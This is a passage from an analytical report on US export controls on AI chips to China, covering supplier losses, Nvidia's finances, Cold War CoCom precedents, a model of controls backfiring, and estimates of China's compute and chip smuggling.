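Nvidia's accounts are a poor guide to how export controls usually affect a company, because an extraordinary boom cushioned it. *Securing Technological Leadership* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report, studies American firms whose Chinese customers were placed on one of three government lists, including the Entity List. It uses a database of supplier relationships to identify which firms had been selling to each Chinese company when BIS named it.

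They first compared the share prices of 156 American suppliers with what a standard model predicted from movements in the wider market, across 250 such events between 2010 and 2022. In the 20 days after the announcement, the shares fell by an average of 2.5% more than the model predicted. That came to $857 million for the average supplier and about $130 billion for all of them.

Crosignani and colleagues compared affected suppliers with other American firms of similar size in the same industry that also exported to China, from three years before a listing to three years after. Affected suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6% and their employment by 6.6%, relative to the comparison firms. Their operating profit fell by a quarter of its average, and banks lent to them on worse terms. Their capital spending didn't fall significantly.

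The suppliers also found no significant number of new customers in the United States or allied countries to replace those they lost. They cut ties with Chinese companies that were not on any list, perhaps because they feared these companies would pass goods on to listed ones. The listed Chinese companies adjusted better. They formed new relationships with Chinese suppliers, and revenue rose at the non-American firms that already sold to them.

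These results are good evidence that losing a Chinese customer hurts an ordinary supplier, but they don't measure the effect of the AI chip controls. The share-price data end in 2022, and most of the listings came before October of that year, when BIS first restricted whole categories of chips. The researchers also excluded 17 of the 156 cases from their main analysis because the first listing of a customer had not produced the supplier's largest share-price fall. This could exaggerate the average loss. They report broadly similar but noisier results with those cases included.

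Forecasts of much greater damage usually assume a much more drastic policy. In 2020 the Boston Consulting Group predicted that American chip companies would lose 37% of their revenue if Washington banned all sales to Chinese customers. *Decoupling Risks* (2025), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, also models a complete break and concludes that the United States should keep chip controls to a minimum. ITIF acknowledges that the real controls are far more limited. These forecasts suggest roughly what American companies might lose if the two countries stopped trading all chips, including the ordinary ones in phones and cars.

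### Whether other buyers took the chips

On revenue, supporters of denial reply that if Nvidia can barely meet American demand, as McGuire says, it will sell any chip it doesn't sell to China to another buyer.

Nvidia's results since the H20 restriction mostly support his view. Total revenue rose by 65% in fiscal 2026, while revenue from Chinese customers fell by about a fifth. In February 2026 Nvidia forecast revenue of $78 billion for the following quarter, assuming no sales of data-centre chips to China, according to Tom's Hardware. In the quarter that ended in October, revenue was $115.8 billion, twice as much as a year earlier, and licensed sales to China made up 2% of it. Nvidia expected about $130 billion in the next quarter, again assuming no revenue from Chinese data centres.

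Nvidia has also been buying as much supply as it can. Fortune (2026) reported that its commitments to suppliers rose from $50.3 billion to $95.2 billion in the three months to January 2026. They reached $390 billion by October, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). A company short of customers would not make commitments that large. If factory capacity, not demand, limits Nvidia's sales, each H200 it makes for China may use capacity that could have gone to an American buyer. The sale would then bring in little extra revenue and might leave an American lab with less compute.

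The reply works less well for finished chips. Nvidia could redirect its future production but not its stock of H20s, because buyers who could get better chips had little use for them. The restriction therefore left it with a $4.5 billion charge. The New York Fed results also suggest that most companies are less able than Nvidia to find new buyers. If the AI boom ended and Nvidia had chips left over, Chinese customers would become much more valuable to it, and the revenue argument would be stronger.

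Advocates of selling say that the lost profits would have paid for American research. Nvidia's accounts offer little sign that it has had to limit its research spending. According to Nvidia's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, research and development spending rose from about $12.9 billion in fiscal 2025 to $18.6 billion in fiscal 2026, though it fell from 9.9% of revenue to 8.6% because revenue grew faster. If Nvidia had also spent 8.6% of the hypothetical $27 billion on research, it would have spent another $2.3 billion, or about an eighth more.

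Nvidia could have found that money elsewhere. In the quarter to October 2026 it returned $28.1 billion to shareholders through dividends and share purchases, more than it had earned from Chinese customers in its best year. A smaller supplier with tight credit might well cut research after losing a large Chinese customer. Crosignani and colleagues did not measure research spending, but they found that capital spending, the closest thing they measured, held steady.

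### Whether Beijing would stay dependent

Selling chips to keep China dependent works only if China is willing to stay dependent. In *US-China*, a commentary for the American Enterprise Institute, Scissors (2026) accuses Huang and others of not understanding that Xi Jinping wants to make China less reliant on the world, and of ignoring how far he has succeeded. CNAS expects Beijing to keep funding its own chip industry whether or not Nvidia's chips are available. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) finds that Chinese policies are steadily pushing foreign suppliers out of markets well beyond AI chips.

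Brookings thinks Chinese officials are willing to accept somewhat weaker AI models now in order to have a strong chip industry later, and it cites payment cards as a precedent. In the early 2000s China kept out Visa and Mastercard, whose networks were better than its own, so that China UnionPay could grow. Merchants got worse service as a result. China lost a World Trade Organization case over this in 2012 and agreed to open the market, but Mastercard did not process a domestic payment there until 2024, by which time UnionPay had caught up.

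Beijing's behaviour since 2025 supports this reading. It discouraged companies from buying the H20 and then held back the H200. Sacks told Bloomberg in December 2025 that China was rejecting American chips because it wanted "semiconductor independence". In April 2026, Lutnick acknowledged that the Chinese government had not let its companies buy the H200.

Despite the refusal, the advocates may still have been right about how dependence works. Paul Triolo, an analyst quoted by Brookings, thinks large purchases of the H200 could have slowed the adoption of Chinese chips and weakened the incentive to write software for them. Huang and Lutnick expected much the same. But Chinese officials could foresee this effect too, and Lutnick had said on television that dependence was the goal.

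Washington's reversals on the H20 had also made it an unreliable supplier, and Brookings argues that officials in Beijing learned to expect the same with the H200. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use China's dependence as leverage. The leverage comes from the threat to cut off supply, and each use of that threat gives China another reason to find a different supplier.

Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent compete with Huawei in cloud computing and AI, and Brookings notes that they would rather not buy chips from a rival. If Beijing let them choose, they would probably buy a lot from Nvidia. The strategy of keeping China dependent on American chips might therefore have worked better before 2022, when Nvidia dominated the market and Beijing had less reason to overrule Chinese companies.

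Renting out compute might suit the strategy better than selling chips, because a cloud company can cut off a customer who rents. Under Rhodium Group's transactional policy, Washington would rely on such rentals and close the other routes to American compute, but the American lead would shrink. Washington has only begun to close those other routes, with its November 2026 rule on foreign data centres. Rhodium Group expects Beijing to keep pursuing self-reliance even if Washington wavers between the two policies.

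## The case that denial only delays: economic theory and the Cold War embargo

A third group of analysts thinks denying China chips can slow it down but can't keep it behind. In the CSIS report *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, Wessner (2026) concludes that controls can delay Chinese progress but cannot secure lasting American leadership, and wants Washington to pair targeted restrictions with steady investment in American innovation. Daniel Bob, who worked on Asian trade policy in the US Senate, writes in *The Limits of U.S. Export Controls on China* (2025) that controls "may buy time" but that the US can win the race only with a dynamic economy at home.

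People who hold this view don't necessarily want to abolish the controls. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* (2026), a think-tank paper, presents them as a way to slow China and calls for better tracking of chips and closer work with allies. The disagreement with supporters of denial is mostly about how long a lead would last.

*AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), from the London think tank Chatham House, gives three reasons why chips will not remain a chokepoint. Demand for AI is so strong that smugglers and middlemen will keep finding ways round the rules. Developers increasingly improve their models through better algorithms and cheaper inference, without more computing power. And countries benefit from AI by using it across their economies, where smaller models are often good enough.

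Supporters of denial reply that better algorithms also help labs that have more chips, and that running AI across a whole economy takes a lot of compute. Chatham House objects to relying on chip controls alone and recommends adding others, including checks on who rents compute through the cloud and limits on what users can ask of advanced models.

### When the buyer can go elsewhere

Economists do not object in principle to export controls that protect national security. Chad Bown writes in *Export Controls* (2020) that they can be the best available policy, because they confront the threat at its source. But a control achieves little if the buyer can get a comparable product from someone else, a condition known as foreign availability.

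Congress made this a legal test in 1979. *NAS Panel Calls for Reform of US Export Controls* explains that officials were supposed to take a product off the control list once the Soviet Union could make an equivalent or buy one from a non-American supplier. The law set no deadline for deciding. A panel of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, found in *Balancing the National Interest* (1987) that the process had virtually broken down, because the Commerce and Defense departments disagreed about what counted as available and the Pentagon could in practice veto any removal. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025), which compares the Cold War controls with today's, recounts how the Pentagon insisted in the 1980s on controlling personal computers that, according to The Economist, anybody could buy "at a thousand different places".

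Economists judge an export control by how much more the target can buy or make once the control begins. China's existing chip output doesn't replace blocked H200s, because Chinese factories would have made those chips anyway. China can make up for the blocked chips only by producing, smuggling or renting more than it would have without the control.

Foreign suppliers sometimes replace American ones quickly. Caterpillar, the American maker of heavy machinery, had about 85% of its Soviet market in 1978. By 1984, after an American embargo and long waits for licences, it had about 15%, according to Multinational Monitor (1987). The Japanese company Komatsu had picked up most of the lost business, so the Soviet Union still got machinery.

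In *Finding Common Ground* (1991), the National Academies concluded that controls imposed by the United States alone hardly affect what the target country can get unless American firms have a "functional monopoly". American firms come close to one in AI chips. American Action Forum reports that Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips accounted for 96% of the world's AI compute in late 2025. The chipmaking equipment industry is also concentrated, but in several countries, with American companies creating 41% of its value added and European and Japanese companies 24% each. An embargo on equipment therefore depends on allies in a way that an embargo on finished AI chips does not.

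Suppliers of other goods face much more competition. In a 2026 survey by the US-China Business Council, 82% of members waiting for delayed licences said a Chinese or other non-American supplier was ready to take the order, according to *America's China Licensing Regime Now Helps Beijing* (2026). The council represents companies that want to sell to China, and the rival products may be worse or more expensive. Still, the survey suggests American licensing covers many goods that would fail the 1979 test.

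### How a shortage can help an industry grow

Even a country with no other supplier may respond by inventing. The economist John Hicks argued in 1932 that when one input becomes relatively expensive, inventors look for ways to use less of it, a process called induced innovation. In AI, this would mean that a shortage of chips leads Chinese labs to design algorithms that need fewer of them and Chinese companies to design their own chips. But induced innovation redirects effort more than it adds to it, because engineers who spend a year saving compute can't spend that year on other work.

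A second mechanism is learning by doing, in which producers improve with practice. *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985), a once-secret CIA assessment, noted that American chipmakers credited much of their progress to the huge number of chips they made. A factory that makes many chips can quickly find out which steps ruin the most. The CIA thought low volume might therefore be holding back Soviet chipmaking.

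An export control can give Chinese chipmakers that volume. Alibaba and ByteDance would rather buy from Nvidia, but if they can't, they have to order from Huawei or another Chinese designer, whose manufacturers then get the practice. The control thus protects Chinese chipmakers much as a Chinese ban on imports would. In November 1985 the CIA reported that Soviet officials were reluctant to buy large numbers of Western personal computers, partly because they feared that imports would stifle production at home.

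But a guaranteed market helps an industry only if it can expand. If SMIC can't get the machines to make more advanced chips, extra orders lead to longer waiting lists and higher prices. Controls on equipment may therefore deny Chinese chipmakers the production experience they would otherwise gain from controls on chips.

Albert Hirschman, in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), described two ways trade creates power. Through the "supply effect", imports strengthen a country by giving it things its economy and army need. Through the "influence effect", the exporter can threaten to stop selling, a threat that is stronger when the buyer gains a lot from the trade and would find it hard to replace. Supporters of denial worry about the supply effect of selling chips, while those who want China to stay dependent on imported chips value the influence effect. Hirschman's theory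 also explains why an embargo may work only for a while. It removes the supply effect at once but gives the buyer a reason to adjust, which makes the buyer harder to influence later.

### A worked example

A simple model with invented numbers shows how these forces could make a control backfire, and how much the outcome depends on their strength. Suppose that without a control, China would start with 100 units of compute and double it every year. The control cuts the starting amount to 40, but China's compute then grows by a factor of 2.4 a year because Chinese chipmakers have their home market to themselves.

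| Years after the control | Compute without the control | Compute with the control | With, as a share of without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| 1 | 200 | 96 | 48% |
| 2 | 400 | 230 | 58% |
| 3 | 800 | 553 | 69% |
| 4 | 1,600 | 1,327 | 83% |
| 5 | 3,200 | 3,185 | just under 100% |
| 6 | 6,400 | 7,644 | 119% |

The control leaves China with less compute than it would otherwise have had until year T, when the two amounts are equal and 40 × 2.4^T = 100 × 2^T. Solving for T gives ln(100/40) ÷ ln(2.4/2), or about 5.0 years. After ten years, China has about 2.5 times as much compute as it would have had without the control.

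The result depends heavily on how much the control speeds up the growth of China's compute. If compute grows by a factor of 2.2 a year instead of 2.4, China takes 9.6 years to reach the level it would have had without the control. If it grows by a factor of 3, China takes only 2.3 years. If growth stays at 2, China always has 60% less compute than it would have had. If restrictions on equipment push growth below 2, the shortfall increases every year, which is roughly what McGuire expects.

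The model should count only the growth that the control causes. FDD (2025) points out that China's drive to make its own chips began before the American controls, so much of the state's spending would have happened anyway and belongs in the scenarios both with and without the control. Evidence from China's chip industry can help show how large the extra growth has been. The model also assumes that the extra growth continues. If it ended after four years, China would stay permanently at 83% of the compute it would otherwise have had.

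Breaking even after five years could be good or bad, depending on how much compute matters in each year, which the model doesn't include. Anthropic would gladly accept a China that is weaker until year five and stronger afterwards, while Jensen Huang would consider that a terrible outcome.

### The embargo on the Soviet bloc

The longest test of these ideas is the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, through which the United States and its allies restricted trade with the Soviet bloc from 1949 to 1994. By the 1980s its members were Japan and every NATO country except Iceland. They met in Paris and agreed on three lists, covering munitions, nuclear energy, and "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. CoCom had no treaty, and each government enforced the lists under its own laws. A member that wanted to sell a listed item could ask the others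 for an exception.

Jennifer Lind and Michael Mastanduno, who has written a history of CoCom, judge that it worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when members kept to a narrow list of militarily important goods. Its discipline weakened in the 1970s as relations with Moscow improved. Members, including the United States, were soon requesting thousands of exceptions a year. The Nixon administration let an American company sell the Soviets machines for grinding precision ball bearings, and the machines probably helped them make their missiles more accurate.

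The Soviet Union also stole technology it could not buy. By the early 1980s, about a thousand KGB agents were working to acquire foreign technology, and a deputy director of the CIA said that intelligence operations had supplied about 75% of the militarily significant Western technology the Soviets had obtained.

The best-known breach involved legitimate companies. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied a Leningrad shipyard with computer-controlled milling equipment. The shipyard used it to make quieter submarine propellers, which made the submarines harder for NATO to track. Galeev and Sastry, in *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, add that the suppliers kept updating the software on site until 1984. The paperwork described the Norwegian goods as spare parts for a civilian facility and the Japanese machines as older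 models that were not on CoCom's lists. Toshiba had previously turned the Soviets down, but changed its mind after learning that French firms were selling them similar machines.

The case shows how foreign availability can spread. Once one supplier had breached the controls, another had a reason to sell, because refusing would only have lost it the order. The case also shows that a few machines can matter more than many finished products.

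### Controlling know-how

A Pentagon advisory panel had drawn much the same conclusion in *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), usually called the Bucy report after the panel's chairman, J. Fred Bucy of the chipmaker Texas Instruments. The panel wanted officials to concentrate controls on design and manufacturing know-how, above all the detailed instructions and teaching that come with a complete factory. It also wanted to control "keystone" equipment, the one specialised machine that an otherwise ordinary production line needs to make a strategic product.

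The panel reasoned that selling a product usually reveals little about how to make it, whereas a country that learns a manufacturing process keeps that ability permanently and can build on it. Officials could therefore drop controls on most finished goods, apart from those of direct military importance, and watch the rest more closely. The panel did not trust buyers' promises not to use manufacturing equipment for military purposes.

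The advice suited several members of the panel, who worked for companies that wanted to sell finished products. It also fitted what the Soviet Union was doing, and the National Academies agreed in 1987 that equipment and know-how deserved more attention than end products. The panel had proposed fewer controls, but officials found its criteria hard to apply. Lind and Mastanduno write that the Pentagon turned them into a list of 15 broad fields, including software and sensors, which helped to expand the controls.

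AI chips don't fit neatly into the Bucy panel's distinction. Buying an H200 doesn't give the buyer the knowledge to make another, which by the panel's reasoning is an argument for selling it. But an H200 is also a tool for producing AI models, which makes it somewhat like keystone equipment. The same ambiguity complicates the present choice between controlling chips and controlling the machines that make them.

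### The Soviet computer lag

Soviet computing is the closest parallel to AI chips. In the late 1960s, Soviet planners decided to copy IBM's System/360, a family of large computers introduced in 1964. *Tales of the Mirror World, Part 2* (2017), a history of Soviet computing, explains that every machine in the family could run the same software, so a successful copy would come with a library of programs. The project, called Ryad, started in 1968 and produced its first machine in 1972, according to TechRadar's *Secrets of Communist computing*. Planners hoped to have 35,000 machines in use across the Soviet bloc by 1980.

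The CIA measured the results by comparing when equivalent civilian products were first delivered in each country. Its estimates, made with information up to November 1984, were:

| Technology | Soviet lag |
|---|---|
| Memory chips | 3 to 5 years |
| Microprocessors | 4 to 6 years |
| Minicomputers | 4 to 6 years |
| Mainframes (Ryad) | 7 to 8 years |
| High-performance magnetic disks | about 10 years or more |

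These figures understate the Soviet lag, since they count a product as matched as soon as the first Soviet unit appears. For mainframes, the CIA added about four years to allow for quantity, quality and price. In 1979 a Soviet official hoped to produce 1,000 of the main Soviet line of minicomputers a year by 1982. By the end of 1981, the American company DEC had installed almost 100,000 of the model that line imitated.

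The lag did not stop the Soviet military from getting computers. The CIA believed there were enough computers for important military projects that needed only a few, and that everyone else, including factories and allied countries, faced the shortage. The CIA's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II* put the technology available for future Soviet weapons about five years behind the West's and found that the gap had narrowed in nearly all key fields. If that pattern holds for China, chip controls would do more to slow its commercial AI than to keep chips from its weapons laboratories.

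The share of the lag that CoCom caused is much harder to estimate. The official who ran the Pentagon's export controls estimated in 1978 that restrictions on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. Using documents supplied by a Soviet defector, the Pentagon later calculated that Soviet acquisitions had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 years in about a decade. But the National Academies judged in 1987 that the Soviets were 5 to 10 years behind in most dual-use technology and might be falling further back.

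Looking at technology the Soviets did buy helps separate the effect of the embargo from that of the Soviet economy. In 1976 a Japanese company handed over a complete computer memory factory in Yerevan, with documentation that would have let the Soviets build copies of it. The factory could produce 120 million bits of memory a year, but made fewer than 8 million in its first 18 months, under 5% of its capacity. In its report, the CIA blamed poor Soviet metals. By then the Japanese company had stopped making that kind of memory. Xerox sold the Soviet Union 4,000 photocopiers, yet a 1975 survey found that 85% of Soviet design offices still copied drawings by hand, according to AFSA's *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today*.

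These failures suggest that the Soviet Union would have lagged even without CoCom. Managers had to meet production quotas, so they avoided the disruption of new methods, and secrecy kept engineers from learning what others had done. Galeev and Sastry describe a truck factory, the state tourist agency and the Soviet Olympic committee all pursuing the same IBM computer, but they still conclude that CoCom broadly worked. Lind and Mastanduno think that it probably slowed the Soviets, but less than their own economy did. The Yerevan factory and the photocopiers favour this explanation, though the effort Moscow put into lobbying against the controls and evading them suggests that the embargo did hurt.

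The Soviet case therefore only partly supports the view that controls just delay progress. CoCom leaked badly, and the Soviet Union could still threaten NATO for four decades. But despite a protected market and strong reasons to catch up, it did not develop the thriving domestic computer industry assumed in the worked example.

### What the Cold War controls cost

The National Academies panel also asked what the controls cost the United States. *Estimate of Direct Economic Costs Associated with U.S. National Security Controls*, by the consultant William Finan, put the losses for 1985 at $9.3 billion and 188,000 jobs. Only $1.4 billion of the $9.3 billion was lost exports to communist countries. Lost exports to other Western countries came to $5.9 billion.

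Western customers could buy most of these goods, but American rules made it tiresome. The United States was the only CoCom member that required foreign buyers to get its permission before reselling a controlled product or selling their own goods that contained controlled American parts. In the panel's survey of 170 companies, 38% had customers who said they would prefer a supplier outside the United States for this reason. Most of the cost therefore came from the rules the United States imposed on friendly countries, and it could have avoided much of that cost without selling anything more to the Soviet Union.

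The $9.3 billion is a rough estimate. Finan thought it too low because it left out long-term damage to customer relations. But the loss to the economy is usually smaller than the lost sales, since workers and factories can make something else. The Congressional Research Service (2000) estimated that export controls in later years cost between $500 million and $14 billion a year in lost gains from trade. Richard Perle, the Pentagon official in charge of the controls, denounced the panel's report, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Battle once again joined over US limits on high-tech exports*.

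The Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds* reports the Pentagon's estimate that the Soviet military would save $500 million to $1 billion a year if it could get the technology CoCom denied it, and that the United States would then have to spend another $7.3 billion to $14.6 billion on defence. Whether the controls saved more than they cost depends on which estimates one accepts.

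The November 2026 rule could create similar costs because it requires licences for some chips bound for data centres in third countries. Operators of those data centres have few alternatives to American chips for now, but the risk would increase if Huawei could make enough good chips to export.

### Where China differs

Some of CoCom's problems have already returned. Lind and Mastanduno note that Washington has repeatedly extended its list of controlled goods, as it did in the Cold War, and that it gave TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix waivers to supply their own factories in China. They also expect it to be harder to keep allies together. CoCom gave its members a regular forum and common lists, whereas American officials now negotiate with each government separately. When Washington announced new controls before its partners did, Chinese firms stockpiled equipment in the interval.

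China also matters far more to those partners than the Soviet bloc did. Trade with the Soviet bloc never exceeded 10% of CoCom members' trade, while China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. China has its own "influence effect", in Hirschman's terms, because it can threaten to close its market or withhold the minerals that chipmakers need. The Soviet Union could not do this on anything like the same scale.

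The most important difference is probably that China builds on the technology it acquires, whereas the Soviet Union lagged even in fields where it could buy what it wanted. China supplies about 80% of the world's exports of solar cells and a similar share of its lithium-ion batteries, both industries it first learned from foreigners. It also recruits engineers from companies such as ASML and TSMC, as Galeev and Sastry point out, while the Soviet Union had little access to foreign talent. This makes the extra growth in the worked example much more plausible for China than for the Soviet Union. However, success in batteries doesn't guarantee success in advanced chips. China has no substitute for EUV machines on the market, and FDD notes that it is still the world's largest importer of chips.

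AI is also advancing much faster than computing did during the Cold War. The research group Epoch AI estimated that the compute used in frontier training runs was growing by a factor of 4.2 a year. If that continues, a developer one year behind the leader would train with about a quarter of the leader's compute, and one seven years behind, as Ryad was, would train with about one part in 23,000. A delay that would have been minor in the 1970s could therefore matter a great deal now, especially if recursive self-improvement, which Rhodium Group considers central to the current debate, begins soon.

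The fast pace of AI can also help the follower. Soviet engineers took seven or eight years to copy an IBM mainframe, but a Chinese lab can train on an American model's outputs within months of its release. AI's pace also limits the lessons about enforcement that can be drawn from CoCom, whose exceptions multiplied in its third decade, whereas the controls on AI chips are only four years old.

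## How much computing power China has and what the shortage limits

Nobody has published a reliable total for the compute that Chinese firms can use, so it is hard to check whether the controls have reduced it. Companies don't disclose how much they rent abroad, and smuggled chips go unreported. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) notes that published estimates of China's data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15. Analysts therefore add up the compute that Chinese firms get from legal imports, Chinese-made chips, smuggling, and rental from data centres abroad.

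### Adding up the channels

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (early 2026), the fullest public count, puts China's total at about 2.8 million H100 equivalents, roughly a seventh of the world's AI compute at the time.

| Channel | Middle estimate (H100e) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Chips from Chinese designers | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
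| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.3 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The figure for legal imports is the most reliable, because Nvidia and AMD are public companies that report their sales. Almost half of it comes from 1.5 million H20s, each counted as 15% of an H100. ChinaTalk estimated the computing power of Chinese chips from shipment figures and advertised performance, which the chips may not reach in practice. Huawei accounts for about three quarters of the Chinese total, measured in H100 equivalents.

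ChinaTalk had much less evidence for rentals. It listed foreign data centres known or thought to serve Chinese firms, including a large cluster that Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia. It gave each one a range of possible sizes and added an allowance for centres nobody had found. It then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws random values from the ranges and adds them up. The result depends on the ranges the analyst chose. ChinaTalk also asked the four largest American cloud companies how much of their compute served Chinese firms, but none would say.

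The rental figure is at least plausible. According to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026), about 9 million of the world's 20 million H100e were available to rent, and renting even a modest share of them could raise China's compute by more than 60%. By ChinaTalk's count of chips inside China, a 60% increase would be about 1.1 million H100e, or an eighth of what was available to rent.

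A companion ChinaTalk article instead estimated how much compute Chinese labs would need to train their models and serve their users, which came to at least 558,000 H100e. It then assumed that the country's chips do useful work only 20% of the time, which raises the total to 2.8 million. ChinaTalk found the match with its other estimate encouraging, but the match depends almost entirely on the 20% assumption. At 30%, the total would be 1.9 million, and at 10% it would be 5.6 million.

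ServerNews' *Китай рассчитывает вчетверо увеличить вычислительные мощности для ИИ к 2030 году* (2026), a Russian news report, gives the Chinese government's own count of the country's computing power as 2,185 exaflops in June 2026, up 177% in a year. One exaflop is a billion billion operations per second. The total equals about 2.2 million H100e if officials counted 16-bit operations, or half that if they counted 8-bit ones. ChinaTalk's figure for chips inside the country was 1.8 million a few months earlier.

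### How many chips smugglers brought in

The smuggling estimate that Feith cited to the Senate, 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e, comes from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which reached its middle figure of 660,000 in two ways.

Epoch AI began with the cases that prosecutors and journalists had uncovered, which involved almost 300,000 H100e. It discounted allegations that might be false or overstated, then assumed that investigators had found between 10% and 80% of all smuggling and scaled the total up accordingly, to about 530,000 H100e. It also multiplied the estimated number of dealers selling restricted chips in China by the volume each might handle, which gave about 700,000. The final figure blends the two results. Its range is wide mostly because no one knows much about the smuggling that investigators missed.

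ChinaTalk's figure is lower than Epoch AI's mainly because ChinaTalk assumed that smugglers brought in older chips. Epoch AI counted only 23% more chips but 47% more compute, because it thought about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, each equivalent to about 2.5 H100s. Using Epoch AI's figure instead would raise China's total to about 3 million H100e. The two estimates aren't independent, since both build on a CNAS estimate of 140,000 chips for 2024.

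A single case can change these estimates substantially. When American prosecutors accused people at the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, ChinaTalk raised its estimate for 2025 from 240,000 H100e to 312,000. Supermicro and the Singapore company Megaspeed account for about 90% of the compute in the cases Epoch AI collected.

Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at its sites. The missing 50,000 would provide as much computing power as about 111,000 H100s, though investigators have not established how many reached China. According to Rhodium Group, leaks about his relationship with a Megaspeed executive led Jensen Huang to resign from Nvidia in November 2026. The Commerce Department put Megaspeed on the Entity List on November 23. Huang was back as chief executive when he testified to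 the Senate on December 3. Senators repeatedly asked how many chips had gone to Megaspeed and got no clear answer, according to *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire 2026).

Trade statistics can help estimate smuggling that investigators have not caught. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. If the $3.2 billion difference consisted of AI servers with as much compute per dollar as those in the Supermicro case, about 180,000 H100e would have reached China through Malaysia alone.

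The discrepancy seems to have grown in 2026. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the suspicious trade that year at $11 billion at least. The same statistics include ordinary servers, but the average price of $350,000 to $450,000 suggests that many of the machines held AI chips. At the Supermicro ratio, $11 billion would buy about 620,000 H100e, almost as much as Epoch AI's estimate for the previous two years combined.

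SemiAnalysis also compares the number of chips leaving factories with the number it can find in data centres outside China, and concludes that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. Converting that figure to H100e requires a guess about the mix of chips. An H100 uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, and a Blackwell roughly 2. The total would be about 1.1 million H100e if all the chips were H100s and 1.9 million if all were Blackwells.

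The SemiAnalysis estimate is well above Epoch AI's middle estimate of 660,000 H100e, but it covers most of another year. Adding the 620,000 H100e suggested by the 2026 trade figures brings Epoch AI's total to about 1.3 million, which is within the SemiAnalysis range. Both estimates could therefore be roughly right if smuggling sped up in 2026.

Chinese models also carry traces of restricted chips. Different chips leave slightly different numerical patterns when they generate a model's random starting values, and some of these patterns survive training. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* found Blackwell's pattern in six models that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group had released since April 2026. Earlier models from the same companies matched Nvidia's older Hopper chips. This is good evidence that the labs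 used Blackwells, but it can't show whether they smuggled the chips into China or rented them abroad. Renting them abroad was generally legal at the time.

### How fast the total is growing

One forecast, made before it became clear that few H200s would reach China, was that the country would acquire 320,000 B300-equivalents in 2026, or about 800,000 H100e. Legal H200s would supply 60% of this, Huawei about a quarter, and smuggled chips much of the rest. Instead, Nvidia's licensed sales came to only about 96,000 chips in its best quarter, and smuggling appears to have been far larger than forecast.

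China's compute grew quickly anyway. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that favours tighter controls, put it at 4.6 million H100e in October 2026, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). About 1 million of that was rented. ChinaTalk counted the same amount of rented compute, so the two totals differ mostly in their estimates of chips inside China. IFP expected 8.8 million H100e in 2027, including 2.8 million rented. The rental forecast could be much too high because IFP made it before the November rule on foreign data centres.

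### How much of the gap the controls explain

The price of smuggled chips is probably the best evidence that the controls reduce China's compute. These chips can sell in China for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch AI. Buyers would not pay that much if they could easily buy equivalent chips from Huawei or rent them from a foreign cloud company.

The size of the reduction is harder to estimate. Before the controls, China provided about 26% of Nvidia's revenue. If Chinese firms had acquired 26% of the world's AI compute, they would have had about 5.2 million H100e in early 2026, almost twice ChinaTalk's figure. But China's share would probably have fallen even without the controls, because American companies have increased their spending so much since then. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* attributes the shortage at Chinese labs to limited capital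 as well as the controls. It points out that Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Alibaba's budget may itself be smaller because of the controls, since a company has less reason to set money aside for chips it can't buy.

The size of the compute gap also depends on whether we compare the chips each country has or the chips it acquires in a year. *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China*, by Adamson, Khan and colleagues, projected in October 2025 that the US would acquire 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 if Washington banned all exports and nobody smuggled chips. If Nvidia could sell China the B30A, a smaller version of its Blackwell chip, the ratio would fall below 4. The ratio of total stocks changes more slowly, because it includes chips that China bought years ago.

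Rhodium Group's scenarios use stocks. They compare all the compute installed in the United States with everything available to Chinese firms, at home or abroad:

| Policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030, slow growth in Chinese chip production | Gap in 2030, fast growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional: Chinese firms rent through American cloud companies | 7 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Strict: no rentals, smuggling or H200 sales | 12 to 1 | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

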